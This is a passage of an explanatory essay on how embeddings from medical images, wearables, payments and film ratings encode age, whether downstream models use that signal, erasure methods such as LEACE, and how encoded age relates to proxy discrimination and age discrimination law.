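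Whatever the exact baseline, simple summaries of spending capture most of the age signal without an encoder. Summaries such as average amounts and the frequency of each type of purchase gave an accuracy of 0.629, and the best embedding added less than four percentage points. A bank that replaced its embeddings with these summaries would therefore hide very little about age.

Some encoders lose part of the age signal. In *Embedding-Aware Feature Discovery*, Sakhno, Sergeev and colleagues (2026) tested a network trained to predict the next transaction on a public Sber dataset of the same size. Its embeddings predicted age with an accuracy of 0.540, compared with 0.645 for CoLES. They then had a language model search the raw transactions for features that the embeddings lacked. Adding these features raised the next-transaction encoder's accuracy to 0.623 but that of CoLES only to 0.649, so the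 next-transaction encoder had evidently lost age information that CoLES kept. This fits the expectation that matching a client with themselves favours stable traits. However, on a private dataset with millions of clients, the two encoders' scores for age were nearly equal, at 0.736 and 0.743, so the training method may matter less with much more data.

### Film ratings

A film recommender system usually learns an embedding for each user and each film from what people watched or rated, and it recommends films whose embeddings match the user's. Privacy researchers study attribute inference attacks, in which an attacker who has obtained the user embeddings infers personal details from them. To infer age, the attacker fits a probe to the users whose ages are known and applies it to everyone else.

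*Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (Resheff, Elazar and colleagues, 2018) reports how accurately classifiers predicted age from user embeddings on MovieLens 1M, a dataset of a million film ratings by 6,040 people. Users were sorted into seven age brackets, the largest containing 34.7% of them. Accuracy was 41.3% with embeddings of 10 numbers, 44.2% with 20 and 44.9% with 50. The embeddings clearly encode age, but the best classifier beat always guessing the largest bracket by only about ten percentage points.

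They also present a theorem that is supposed to show that such leakage is unavoidable. Let v be what a user thinks of a film, v̂ the system's prediction and d the user's age. I stands for mutual information, and H(v | d) for the uncertainty about v that remains once age is known. The theorem states that

if I(v; v̂) > H(v | d), then I(v̂; d) > 0

If a recommender's predictions are good enough, they must contain information about age, and so must the user embeddings behind them. Resheff and colleagues conclude from this theorem that every meaningful recommender leaks every user characteristic, but its condition is far too demanding to support that conclusion. Suppose users are equally likely to like or dislike a film, so there is one bit of uncertainty, and knowing their age removes 0.05 bits. The theorem then applies only if the predictions remove more than 0.95 bits. If likes and dislikes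 are equally easy to predict, the recommender would have to be right more than 99.4% of the time. No film recommender comes close to that accuracy, so the evidence for leakage has to come from experiments.

*Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used three age groups (under 35, 35 to 45 and over 45) and two kinds of recommender. The attacker, a small neural network, was trained to predict age group from the embeddings of 80% of users. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares correctly identified in each group, was 0.59 and 0.61 for the two recommenders on MovieLens 1M, and 0.52 and 0.53 on an older version of the dataset with 943 users. Always guessing the same group would give 0.33. On the larger dataset, the attacker's ordinary accuracy was higher, at 0.70 and 0.72, but always guessing the largest group would have scored about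 0.57.

### What counts as training without labels

Researchers use "self-supervised" for encoders trained on quite different material. Yang and colleagues apply it to CheXzero because its training images had no disease labels, but each image came with a radiologist's report. Those reports can help a model encode age even without stating it, since they mention things that become more common with age, such as pacemakers and hardened arteries. Both CT papers also call their encoder self-supervised, but that alone doesn't rule out training on reports.

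A few encoders learn from ages directly. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) compared five publicly available encoders. One of them, SAM-Med3D, learned from outlines of organs. Another, AnatCL, was trained to give similar embeddings to scans of people of similar age. A high age score for AnatCL would not show whether embeddings encode age when training doesn't use it, and a developer who downloads an encoder may not realise that age was part of its training.

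### Body and behaviour compared

The table summarises the main results. These encoders' training losses did not use age, as far as the papers describe them, though age influenced the choice of Apple's behavioural encoder.

| Data | What the encoder learned from | People | Probe | Score for age | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | Scans; use of reports unclear | 12,498 patients aged 55–74 | Linear | Error of 2.7 to 3.1 years | About 4.1 years, guessing the mean |
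| Chest X-ray (CheXzero) | Scans and radiologists' reports | 480 images, balanced by age | Linear | AUC 0.94 for ages 18–40 | 0.5, chance |
| Brain MRI (BrainG3N) | Scans only | 17,399 people aged 5–98 | Linear | Error of 4.4 years | No guessing baseline; other encoders 7.3 to 12.5 |
| Brain MRI (BrainSegFounder) | Scans only | 546 people in autism research | Linear, middle layer | R² 0.36 | 0.43, untrained network |
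| EEG | Recordings only | 3,367 sessions, many with children | Small attention network | Error of 3.1 years | 10.1 years, guessing the mean |
| Watch, pulse | Same-person pairs | US adults in Apple's study | Linear | Error of 2.9 years | No guessing baseline |
| Watch and phone, behaviour | Same-person pairs | US adults in Apple's study | Linear | Error of 3.7 years | 7.9 years, simple statistics |
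| Card payments (LATTE) | Same-client pairs and generated text | 50,000 bank clients | Decision trees | Accuracy 0.67, probably four groups | 0.63, simple statistics |
| Film ratings, three groups | Ratings | 6,040 users | Small neural network | Balanced accuracy 0.61 | 0.33, chance |
| Film ratings, seven groups | Ratings | 6,040 users | Small neural network | Accuracy 0.45 | 0.35, largest group |

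The scores can't reliably rank the rows. The CT probe's error in years is among the smallest, but it did only modestly better than guessing because its patients were so close in age. The last two rows describe the same users, and their scores differ largely because one study used three age groups and the other used seven. Studies of the same kind of image also divide ages differently. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) puts all chest X-ray patients under 40 in one group, whereas Yang and colleagues split them at 18.

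The results suggest that physical data encode age more precisely than behavioural data. Apple's study offers the fairest comparison because it trained both encoders on pairs of recordings from the same person and probed them in the same way. The pulse encoder's error was about nine months smaller, even though some of the behavioural encoder's measures describe the body and some already use age. Film ratings, which contain no physical measurements, gave much weaker results. A likely reason is that arteries stiffen and brain tissue shrinks with age in nearly everyone, whereas what people watch also depends on taste, income and the people they live with.

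Card payments may not fit this pattern. An accuracy of 65% can't be compared directly with an error of three years, because an estimate that is only one year off counts as a complete miss if it falls in the wrong age group. If the four groups hold equal numbers of clients, and ages and the classifier's estimates are bell-shaped, reaching 65% requires a correlation of about 0.9 between estimated and true age, which would put payments close to EEG. The correlation could be much lower if some clients, such as students and pensioners, are easy to place and others are not. A classifier that always placed 53% of clients correctly and guessed at random for the rest would also be right 65% of the time, but with a correlation of only about 0.7. The average error in years for the same clients would show which case is closer to the truth, but neither payment study reports it.

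## Do later models use the age they could read?

A successful probe shows only that a head could use age. The grocer's head, for example, did not use it when offering delivery slots. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar and colleagues, 2020) cites a similar result from a real language model, in which probes by Ravichander and colleagues recovered linguistic properties that the model had not needed for its training task.

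### Removing a signal to see whether it mattered

Elazar and colleagues proposed a more direct test, which removes a property from the embedding and measures how the model's behaviour changes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the procedure in four steps. First, the researcher confirms that the embedding contains the property. Second, they remove it and measure how much worse the model does at its main task. Third, as a control, they remove the same amount of random information, because deleting anything from an embedding may do some harm. If removing age lowers performance no more than the control does, the drop is not evidence that the head used age. Finally, they add the property back and check that performance recovers.

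*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that the test assumes the removal is precise. The head looks less dependent on age than it is if the method leaves part of the age signal behind, and more dependent if the method also removes information about illness.

Results also depend on whether the researcher refits the head after deleting the signal. With an unchanged head, the test measures how far its predictions relied on that signal. Refitting the head to the altered embeddings shows how well a head can do without the signal, and other parts of the embedding may make up for the loss. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues saw a large difference in *LEACE* (2023), where a head predicted occupations from short biographies. Erasing gender from the embeddings reduced a measure of the gap between men's and women's results from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they refitted the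 head.

### Two ways to take age out

The simplest method is residualization. The researcher fits a regression that predicts each coordinate of the embedding from age, then keeps only what the regression fails to predict. Let x be a person's embedding, a their age, ā the mean age and σ² the variance of age. If c is the list of covariances between each coordinate and age, the new embedding is

x̃ = x − c·(a − ā) / σ²

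LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses the same list c, but it replaces the person's actual age with â, the best linear prediction of age from the embedding itself:

x̃ = x − c·(â − ā) / (R²σ²)

Here R² is that of the prediction â. This is a special case of the general formula, which also handles attributes with several categories:

x̃ = x − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (x − μ)

In this version, μ is the average embedding, Σ is the covariance matrix of the embedding coordinates, and P is the projection onto the directions that covary with age after rescaling by Σ^−½. Both methods leave every coordinate with zero covariance with age, so no linear probe fitted to the same people can predict age better than guessing the mean. LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the embeddings of any linear formula that achieves this without using a person's true age.

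Suppose a customer's embedding has two numbers, one reflecting spending at pharmacies and the other spending at garden centres. The numbers are a + u and a + v, where a is the customer's age in standard deviations from the mean, and u and v represent the customer's other reasons for spending. These three quantities are independent, and each has a variance of 1. A customer with a = 1, u = 0.4 and v = −0.2 has the embedding (1.4, 0.8).

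Each number has a covariance of 1 with age, so residualization subtracts 1 from both and leaves (0.4, −0.2), which is exactly u and v. LEACE uses the best linear prediction of age, which is a third of the sum of the two numbers, or 0.73, with an R² of 2/3. It divides 0.73 by 0.67 and subtracts the result, 1.1, from both numbers, which leaves (0.3, −0.3). For any customer, LEACE keeps only the difference between the two numbers and discards their sum, which mixes age with the other reasons for spending. A head that needed u + v could still compute it exactly after residualization, but LEACE would remove it entirely.

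Residualization can be so selective because it uses each person's true age, including the ages of people the head is later applied to. Afterward, a linear probe can recover very little of the removed attribute. In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023), residualizing chest X-ray embeddings raised a probe's average error in predicting age from 8.0 to 11.0 years and reduced the AUC for sex from 0.979 to 0.507.

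However, a nonlinear probe may find more than before. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* warns that a version of LEACE that uses true labels, as residualization does, can increase the information a nonlinear model can extract. Suppose one coordinate counts purchases, and older customers average 2.3 while younger ones average 2. Subtracting 0.3 from every older customer's count equalises the averages, but now every fractional count belongs to an older customer. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on hospital X-rays. After residualization to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, a neural network became better at detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Its AUC rose by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on the encoder.

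### Which patient attributes matter to X-ray heads

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether later models use the patient attributes encoded in medical embeddings. It used 230,697 X-rays of 60,518 patients from MIMIC-CXR and six frozen encoders, none of them trained on MIMIC-CXR. Logistic regressions predicted ten findings from the embeddings, such as fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart. The 24 patient attributes tested were age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 diagnoses from hospital records.

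Kim and colleagues residualized the embeddings, refitted the head and recorded how far its AUC fell. They did this for each of the 1,440 combinations of attribute, finding and encoder, and the table shows some of the averages. An odds ratio is the odds of a finding in patients with an attribute divided by the odds in patients without it. If 60% of patients with heart failure and 50% of the others have fluid in the lungs, the odds are 1.5 and 1, so the odds ratio is 1.5. The table gives each attribute's average association as an odds ratio and ignores its direction, so halving the odds counts the same as doubling them.

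| Attribute | Rank by use | Encoding (linear probe) | Typical odds ratio with a finding | Fall in AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 | AUC 0.774 | 1.47 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 2 | AUC 0.775 | 1.41 | 0.015 |
| Age | 3 | R² 0.555 | 1.25 | 0.012 |
| Acute kidney injury | 4 | AUC 0.708 | 1.42 | 0.011 |
| Anaemia | 5 | AUC 0.672 | 1.33 | 0.009 |
| Race (Black or White) | 14 | AUC 0.830 | 1.27 | 0.0015 |
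| Sex | 21 | AUC 0.942 | 1.10 | Under 0.001 |

A linear probe could predict sex from the embeddings almost perfectly, yet removing that information made practically no difference to the heads. The embeddings also encoded age well, but the heads did worse without it. Kim and colleagues attribute this to age's stronger association with the findings. Enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs, both visible on the X-ray, become more common with age.

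Across all the combinations, the strength of the association between attribute and finding explained 50.6% of the variation in how much later models used the attribute. For the 22 attributes with two categories, how strongly the embeddings encoded the attribute explained only another 0.6%. The choice of encoder made no detectable difference, and the rankings of attributes were almost identical for every pair of encoders, with correlations above 0.96.

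Part of this relationship is expected, since an attribute that is equally common in patients with and without pneumonia can't help much to detect pneumonia. The association also doesn't fully predict how much removing an attribute lowers performance. Race had about the same average association with the findings as age, but removing it lowered performance only an eighth as much. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a few findings in which race matters more and to illnesses that are more common in one racial group. When they predicted each finding's results from the other nine, the prediction beat a constant guess for only six of the ten.

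The X-rays could have influenced the diagnoses. A doctor who sees signs of heart failure on an X-ray may go on to diagnose it, which would inflate the association. Excluding the five conditions most prone to this problem left the association almost unchanged. But all the patients came from one Boston hospital, many from intensive care or the emergency department, and no public X-ray collection elsewhere has the diagnoses needed to repeat the test.

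The removal was also only linear, and a neural network could still identify sex from the residualized embeddings with an AUC of 0.97, and race with 0.91. These scores are higher than the linear probe's before the removal. That fits EleutherAI's warning, although a network might have done as well on the original embeddings. To check whether this affected the ranking, Kim and colleagues erased five attributes with a nonlinear method and compared the results with those of removing random directions. Heart failure and age still mattered most, and sex and race least. The result for sex is therefore fairly reliable for linear heads on frozen embeddings, but a head that is more complex or trained together with the encoder might use sex more.

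### Removing age without narrowing the gaps

If heads use age, removing it might reduce differences between age groups. Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together, then compared AUC between men and women and between patients under 50, from 50 to 69, and 70 or over. Overall AUC fell by 0.026, but the gaps between groups widened by only 0.0003 on average and narrowed in 58 of 120 comparisons. The test could detect an average reduction as small as about 0.002.

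Whether the heads used race also had little effect on the disparity between racial groups. The difference in AUC between the best and worst of four groups averaged 0.071 across the six encoders, and 0.070 after race was removed. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened it to 0.079, because the heads lost more useful information for some groups than for others. Some of the gap is probably noise, since the best and worst of four groups will differ even if a model works equally well for all of them, especially when some groups are small.

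### Erasing demographics changes who is underdiagnosed

Askari and Golnari obtained a very different result in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. They used LEACE to erase age, sex and race together from embeddings of CheXpert X-rays, then trained new heads. They measured disparity by the underdiagnosis gap. A patient is underdiagnosed if the head labels the X-ray "No Finding" when disease is present, and the gap is the difference in underdiagnosis rate between one age group and the largest age group. They used the same cut-off for the label for all patients.

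The table shows the results for heads that were small neural networks. BiomedCLIP is an encoder trained on biomedical images and their captions.

| Age group | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 59 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |

Before the erasure, heads on BiomedCLIP embeddings had a missed-disease rate 16.7 percentage points higher in patients under 40 than in the comparison group. Afterwards the difference was 5.4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 7.3 to 15.3 points, but it is based on only three training runs. On RAD-DINO the reduction was 3.5 points. AUC fell by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO.

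Not every group benefited from the erasure. On BiomedCLIP, the gap for patients aged 80 and over went from −0.027 to +0.035. The heads missed disease in these patients less often than in the comparison group before the erasure, and more often after it.

After LEACE, the gap for the under-40s shrank by about two thirds on BiomedCLIP and a quarter on RAD-DINO, possibly because more age information survived in the RAD-DINO embeddings. A neural-network probe could barely detect age in the BiomedCLIP embeddings, with an AUC of 0.561, but still reached 0.692 on RAD-DINO. If the heads used age, the gap should shrink more where less age information survived, as it did here, but two encoders are too few to establish a pattern. The experiment also can't show how much of the change came from removing age, because it removed sex and race at the same time.

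### Why gaps in error rates can move when AUC gaps do not

The two findings can both be true because they concern different measures. AUC within an age group depends only on how the head ranks patients of that age. If a head adds the same amount to every young patient's score, their ranking stays the same, but more of them cross a shared cut-off.

He and colleagues make the point precisely by dividing AUC into parts. AUC compares pairs of one healthy and one ill patient, who may belong to different groups. Let AUC(g, h) be the chance of a correct ranking when the healthy patient is from group g and the ill patient from group h, and let w(g, h) be the share of pairs of that kind. Then

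AUC = Σ w(g, h) · AUC(g, h), summed over all combinations of groups

A shift in one group's scores can change only the terms in which g and h differ.

In an invented example, a head gives every patient a health score, and a hospital treats anyone who scores above 1 as healthy. Of 1,000 younger patients, 600 are healthy, compared with 400 of 1,000 older ones. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Among older patients, the ill average 0 and the healthy average 1.5. The head adds 0.4 to each younger patient's score because younger people are more often healthy.

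| | Original scores | Without the extra 0.4 | After linear erasure of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill younger patients labelled healthy | 27% | 16% | 10% |
| Ill older patients labelled healthy | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| AUC within each age group | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| AUC for all patients | 0.864 | 0.856 | 0.843 |

Removing the extra 0.4 closes an underdiagnosis gap of 11 percentage points. It lowers overall AUC by only 0.008 and leaves AUC within each age group unchanged. An auditor who compared only the two groups' AUCs would have seen no disparity before or after the change.

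The last column shows what happens when a linear method erases age completely. The two groups' average scores become equal, although the younger group's should be higher because more of its patients are healthy. To equalise the averages, the erasure has to score younger patients 0.3 below older patients in the same state of health, which makes underdiagnosis more common among older patients. A proof by He and colleagues shows that a linear head can't avoid this kind of distortion if it remains informative and the groups differ in how common the outcome is. This could explain why the gap for the over-80s changed sign, since patients of that age are probably the least likely to have a clear X-ray. But the proof applies to linear heads, and the published gaps come from neural networks, which may avoid the distortion.

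The figures from Boston are consistent with this account. Kim and colleagues found that false-positive rates at a single cut-off differed by 0.14 to 0.17 between age groups and between racial groups, while AUCs differed by 0.05 to 0.07. In their removal test, they tracked only the AUC gaps. Measuring error rates on the same embeddings before and after residualization would show whether the choice of measure explains the disagreement.

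That may not be the full explanation. Kim and colleagues excluded "No Finding", the only label the underdiagnosis gap is based on. Young patients are more likely to have a clear X-ray, so age should help a head predict that label more than it helps predict, say, a collapsed lung. Kim and colleagues' youngest group also included everyone under 50, whereas Askari and Golnari found the largest gap among patients under 40.

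The erasures also differed in what they removed. Residualization on age in years removes a straight-line relationship with age. LEACE with four age bands also removes coordinates that are high in middle age and low at younger and older ages, and it removes other information mixed in with age, as in the shopping example. Some of the change in underdiagnosis could therefore come from information about illness that LEACE deleted along with age. A control that erased random directions would help separate that effect from the effect of removing age, but the CheXpert experiment didn't include one.

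Finally, the CheXpert result may not hold at other hospitals. Askari and Golnari examined a second collection, NIH ChestX-ray14, but did not try the erasure there. Its gaps already followed a different pattern, with underdiagnosis rates 6 to 10 points lower for patients aged 60 to 79 than for those aged 40 to 59.

### Erasing age did not protect privacy

Someone can also use a head's outputs to work out whether a particular patient was in its training data, which is called a membership inference attack. Askari and Golnari tested whether these attacks work better on patients whose demographics are strongly encoded. They trained 200 heads, each on a random half of the patients, and compared each record's scores from heads trained on that patient with its scores from heads that were not.

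How strongly an embedding encoded a patient's age, sex or race was almost unrelated to that patient's vulnerability. On CheXpert, none of the 72 correlations exceeded 0.035 in absolute value. The only clear relationship was for age in the NIH data, in networks trained for a long time, where stronger encoding went with slightly lower vulnerability.

Erasing demographics barely changed the attack's AUC either. For neural-network heads, it went from 0.698 to 0.700 on BiomedCLIP and from 0.907 to 0.913 on RAD-DINO. But cutting training on RAD-DINO embeddings from 30 passes through the data to 5 lowered the AUC from 0.907 to 0.694, and the network diagnosed disease equally well. Patients with unusual X-rays or many findings were most at risk.

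### When the training labels shape the embedding

In an older study, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 neural networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the task, the training method and its settings. They then froze each network and trained a probe to predict demographic attributes from its embedding. For the "No Finding" task, networks that encoded age more strongly also had larger gaps in false-positive rates between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100, with a correlation of 0.82. Across tasks, the age gaps were as large as 30 percentage points.

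A correlation across networks can't show that they used age, but the way Yang and colleagues trained them offers a plausible explanation for it. They trained the whole network, including the embedding, on disease labels. If age helped to predict those labels, training would have strengthened the age signal because the network used it. A frozen encoder learns its embedding before anyone chooses the head's task, so how strongly it encodes age need not indicate how much a later head will use it. That may be why age encoding predicted unfairness here but poorly predicted how much heads used age in the tests on frozen encoders.

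Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing a network for use at other hospitals, using data from the original hospital only. They then measured fairness on other collections in 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the network whose embedding contained the least demographic information led to smaller fairness gaps on those collections than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Low encoding may therefore be a useful criterion even when nobody has shown that the network uses the attribute, perhaps because the relationship between age and disease differs between hospitals.

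### Gaps that begin in the encoder's training data

Even if the head doesn't use age, it can perform differently across age groups because the encoder represents some ages better than others. In *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained encoders without labels on two sets of 904,170 retinal photographs. In the set from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, the average age was 69, with 1.5% of images from people under 40 and 51.8% from people over 70. In the set from a diabetes prevention programme in Shanghai, the average age was 47, with 27.9% of images from people under 40 and 3.6% from people over 70.

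They then used both encoders to detect diabetic eye disease in London patients. With linear heads, the Shanghai encoder's AUC was 0.073 higher than the London encoder's for patients under 40 and 0.047 lower for patients over 70. The two did about equally well for patients between those ages. Each encoder therefore had an advantage in the age group that was better represented in its training data. The sex and ethnic mix of the training data had no consistent effect of this kind. The Shanghai encoder was trained only on data from Chinese patients, yet it sometimes did better than the London encoder on White and Black patients.

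The two sets also differed in country, cameras and rates of disease, so age might not be the cause. To test the effect of age more directly, Zhou and colleagues replaced about a third of the London images with 300,000 synthetic ones that matched the ages of the young people in Shanghai. The new encoder detected diabetic retinopathy significantly better in young patients, and its overall performance stayed about the same. This supports age as the cause, although the synthetic images may have differed from the London photographs in other ways.

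These are differences in AUC within age groups, the same kind of measure that did not change in the Boston test. If an encoder captures too little detail about young people's eyes, erasing age from the embedding cannot restore that detail, so it could close the gap only by making predictions worse for older patients. Removing age can at most correct how a head uses the information already in the embedding. Better training data can improve the ranking for the group on which the encoder performs poorly.

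## When does encoded age become proxy discrimination?

Lawyers and computer scientists define proxy discrimination in at least four ways, so the same head's use of an age signal can count as proxy discrimination under one definition but not another.

### Four definitions and one lender

Suppose 1,000 people under 60 and 1,000 people aged 60 or over apply for a loan. If they all got one, 5% of the younger group and 10% of the older group would default. In this invented example, the whole difference comes from tight budgets, meaning spending nearly all of one's income. At any age, 14% of people with tight budgets would default, compared with 4% of everyone else. Because many older applicants live on small pensions, 600 of them have tight budgets, compared with 100 of the younger ones.

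The lender has an embedding of each applicant's spending and is choosing between three heads, each of which reads one number from it. The budget head reads how tight the applicant's budget is. The pharmacy head reads spending at pharmacies, which is high for 800 older and 200 younger applicants. The petrol head reads spending at rural petrol stations. The lender's rural customers are older than its urban ones because it once took over a rural bank with mostly older customers, not because ageing makes people move to the country. Among people of the same age, neither pharmacy spending nor rural petrol spending is related to default.

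If a proxy is any input correlated with age, all three heads use one. This definition is easy to apply because it requires only a probe, but it covers almost every fact about a person's finances, including income, home ownership and length of credit history. A lender that avoided all such inputs would have little information left to base decisions on.

Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), use a narrower definition. An input is a proxy if its usefulness comes at least partly from its correlation with the protected attribute. By this definition, the budget head doesn't rely on a proxy, because tight budgets predict default equally well in both age groups. The pharmacy head does, because heavy pharmacy spenders default more often than light spenders (9% versus 6%) only because most heavy spenders are older. Prince and Schwarcz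 argue that a model denied a predictive attribute will tend to find such proxies on its own unless other data capture the reason the attribute matters. Here, pharmacy spending would add nothing to the predictions of a head that could also read the budget number.

Computer scientists have proposed causal definitions. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues look for paths along which a protected attribute influences a decision. Ageing leads to retirement, which tightens budgets, and to illness, which raises pharmacy spending, so both heads lie on a causal path from age to refusal. The petrol head doesn't, because making an applicant older would not change where they buy petrol. The analyst may also mark some paths on the causal diagram as acceptable, though choosing them is a moral judgement that the diagram can't settle. Many would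 accept the path through budgets.

| What the head reads | Correlated with age | Useful because it stands in for age | On a causal path from age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightness of budget | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pharmacy spending | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rural petrol spending | Yes | Yes | No |

The last definition requires intent, so it depends on the lender's reason for using an input. A manager who adopted the budget head to turn away pensioners would be discriminating, while another bank could use an identical head innocently. Prince and Schwarcz would also count the manager's choice as proxy discrimination, because their definition depends on why the input is useful to the person using it. Intent is hard to find in an embedding because training sets its values and nobody chooses them individually.

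A real embedding also mixes budgets, medicines and petrol across many coordinates. The tests of use on medical embeddings wouldn't separate them, because erasing the age signal would change the predictions of the budget head as well as those of the pharmacy head. A method from *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) does separate them. The analyst fits a model that includes age, then averages its predictions over the ages in the population:

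h(x) = Σₐ E[Y | X = x, A = a] · Pr(A = a)

Here Y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, X is the input and A is the age group. When the model includes age, it predicts a 5% risk for younger people and a 10% risk for older people, whether their pharmacy spending is heavy or light. Averaging these two risks gives 7.5% for everyone, so the penalty for pharmacy spending disappears. The predictions based on budgets stay at 14% and 4%. Fitting the model requires known ages, and the calculation is only as accurate as the model's estimates for rare combinations, such as young people with spending typical of older people.

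### Real risk and the reply to it

The best argument for allowing age-linked signals is that some of them measure a borrower's ability to repay. Refusing everyone with a tight budget would prevent 98 of the 150 defaults by turning away 700 people, while refusing heavy pharmacy spenders would prevent 90 by turning away 1,000. A lender that ignored budgets altogether would charge careful borrowers for other people's defaults. It would also harm some borrowers by lending them money they could not afford to repay.

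Competition also pushes insurers to separate customers by risk. Blier-Wong describes an insurer that charges all houses in a class the same premium while a rival uses an image model to identify those with sound roofs. The rival offers the owners of those houses lower premiums and they switch, leaving the first insurer with worse risks, so it has to raise its price. The same thing could happen to an insurer that pooled young and old customers while its competitors did not.

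Even an accurate model can be open to objection. The budget head is a sound measure of risk, yet it refuses 60% of older applicants and 10% of younger ones, and 86% of the people it refuses would have repaid. Finer classification can also raise someone's premium even when their own risk hasn't changed. According to Blier-Wong, the household loses an implicit subsidy and may find cover unaffordable. The record of past defaults may also reflect earlier unfairness.

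The argument from real risk is also much weaker for the pharmacy head than for the budget head. The pharmacy head would refuse 320 of the 400 older applicants with sound budgets, although they are as safe as younger applicants with sound budgets. If a direct measure of the risk is available, there is little reason to use the proxy. If none is available, the lender has to choose between pooling people and judging them by their age group, and more data about defaults won't settle that choice.

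### Facebook's audiences without age

In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords exclude protected groups from seeing housing advertisements. Facebook already offered Lookalike Audiences, a tool that found users similar to the people on an advertiser's list. In a settlement a year later, it agreed to build a second version, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, employment and credit advertisements. The new version ignored users' age, gender, postcode, school, relationship status, interests, and religious and political views. Facebook kept both tools running, so researchers had a rare chance to test fairness through unawareness on a large commercial system by giving both tools the same list.

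Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues did this in *Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”* (2019, final version 2022). They drew their lists from New York's public voter records, including six for the age test, each covering a single age band, from 18–24 up to 65 and over. Each tool turned each list into an audience of about 2.3 million US users. They then paid to show both audiences from each list the same bland advertisement for Google's search engine, and Facebook's reports gave the age bands of the people who saw it.

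Both tools reached older people when given lists of older people. They differed most on the list of people aged 65 and over, for which the modified tool reached people who were up to six years younger on average than the other tool did. The youngest and oldest lists were at least 41 years apart, so withholding age and several of its obvious proxies removed only a modest part of the pattern.

The results for gender were similar. With a list of women, 96.1% of the people reached by the original tool were women, compared with 91.2% for the modified one. With lists of men, over 99% of the people reached by the original tool were men, compared with over 95% for the modified one.

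These numbers describe the people who saw the advertisement, who are only part of the audience. Facebook's delivery system chooses them and can add its own skew. Even with the original tool, a list with equal numbers of men and women reached about 70% men. Comparing the two tools is safer than trusting either figure alone, since ads for both went through the same delivery system. The mean ages are also approximate, because the researchers calculated them from the midpoints of the age bands, and the band for 65 and over has no natural midpoint.

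Sapiezynski and colleagues avoided the delivery problem in a separate test of race. They built audiences from lists of 10,000 Black and 10,000 White voters from North Carolina, then used the audience sizes Facebook quoted to advertisers to estimate how many other voters of known race each audience contained. The modified tool's audience from the Black list contained 62.3% of the Black voters in a large reference group and 12.3% of the White voters. The original tool's audience contained 61.0% and 16.0%, so the modification had not reduced the skew. Most members of these audiences were not in the voter records, and their race is unknown.

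The researchers also simulated an employer looking for people like its current staff. They guessed 12 million short email addresses at Facebook's own domain, and 11,000 matched users. They then used the modified tool to target a job advertisement based on this list. The audience it reached was 88% men and 48% men aged 25 to 34. For an advertisement based on random phone numbers, those figures were 54% and 15%. Facebook reported that its workforce was 63% male, so the tool or the delivery system may have exaggerated the skew. However, employees with short addresses may not be typical of the workforce.

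The age test is an unusually clear example of proxies as Prince and Schwarcz define them. The people on each list had little in common except their age and being New York voters, so the inputs that helped the tool find similar users did so mostly by standing in for age. A real employer's list would also reflect skills and occupations. Facebook did not disclose how either tool measured similarity, so the experiment is evidence about unawareness in general, not embeddings in particular. Sapiezynski and colleagues do not accuse Facebook of building the tool badly or breaking the settlement.

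In June 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a housing case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of that year. It also chose to withdraw the tool for employment and credit ads. The settlement required a new system to even out the delivery of housing ads, with targets for sex and estimated race or ethnicity but not for age, which US housing law does not list as a protected characteristic.

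### What makes a firm liable

No major age discrimination law makes a firm liable merely because an embedding encodes age. Beyond that, the rules differ by country and type of decision.

| Law | When the model uses an age signal | When age groups fare differently |
|---|---|---|
| US federal employment law, age 40 and over | Liability if the employer acted because of age | Liability if a specific practice caused the gap, unless it rests on a reasonable factor other than age |
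| US federal credit rule since July 2026 | Liability for a proxy only if the lender intended it; limited use of age itself is lawful | No liability without intent |
| EU employment law | Direct discrimination if the criterion is inseparable from age, unless an exception applies | Liability unless the employer can justify the practice |
| Insurance law in most US states | Usually lawful if the difference reflects expected cost | Not enough by itself |

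### Hiring in the United States

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over, so a model that disfavoured applicants in their twenties would not violate it. Under the Act, disparate treatment means that an employer acted because of age. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harmed older people significantly more than younger ones, whatever the employer intended.

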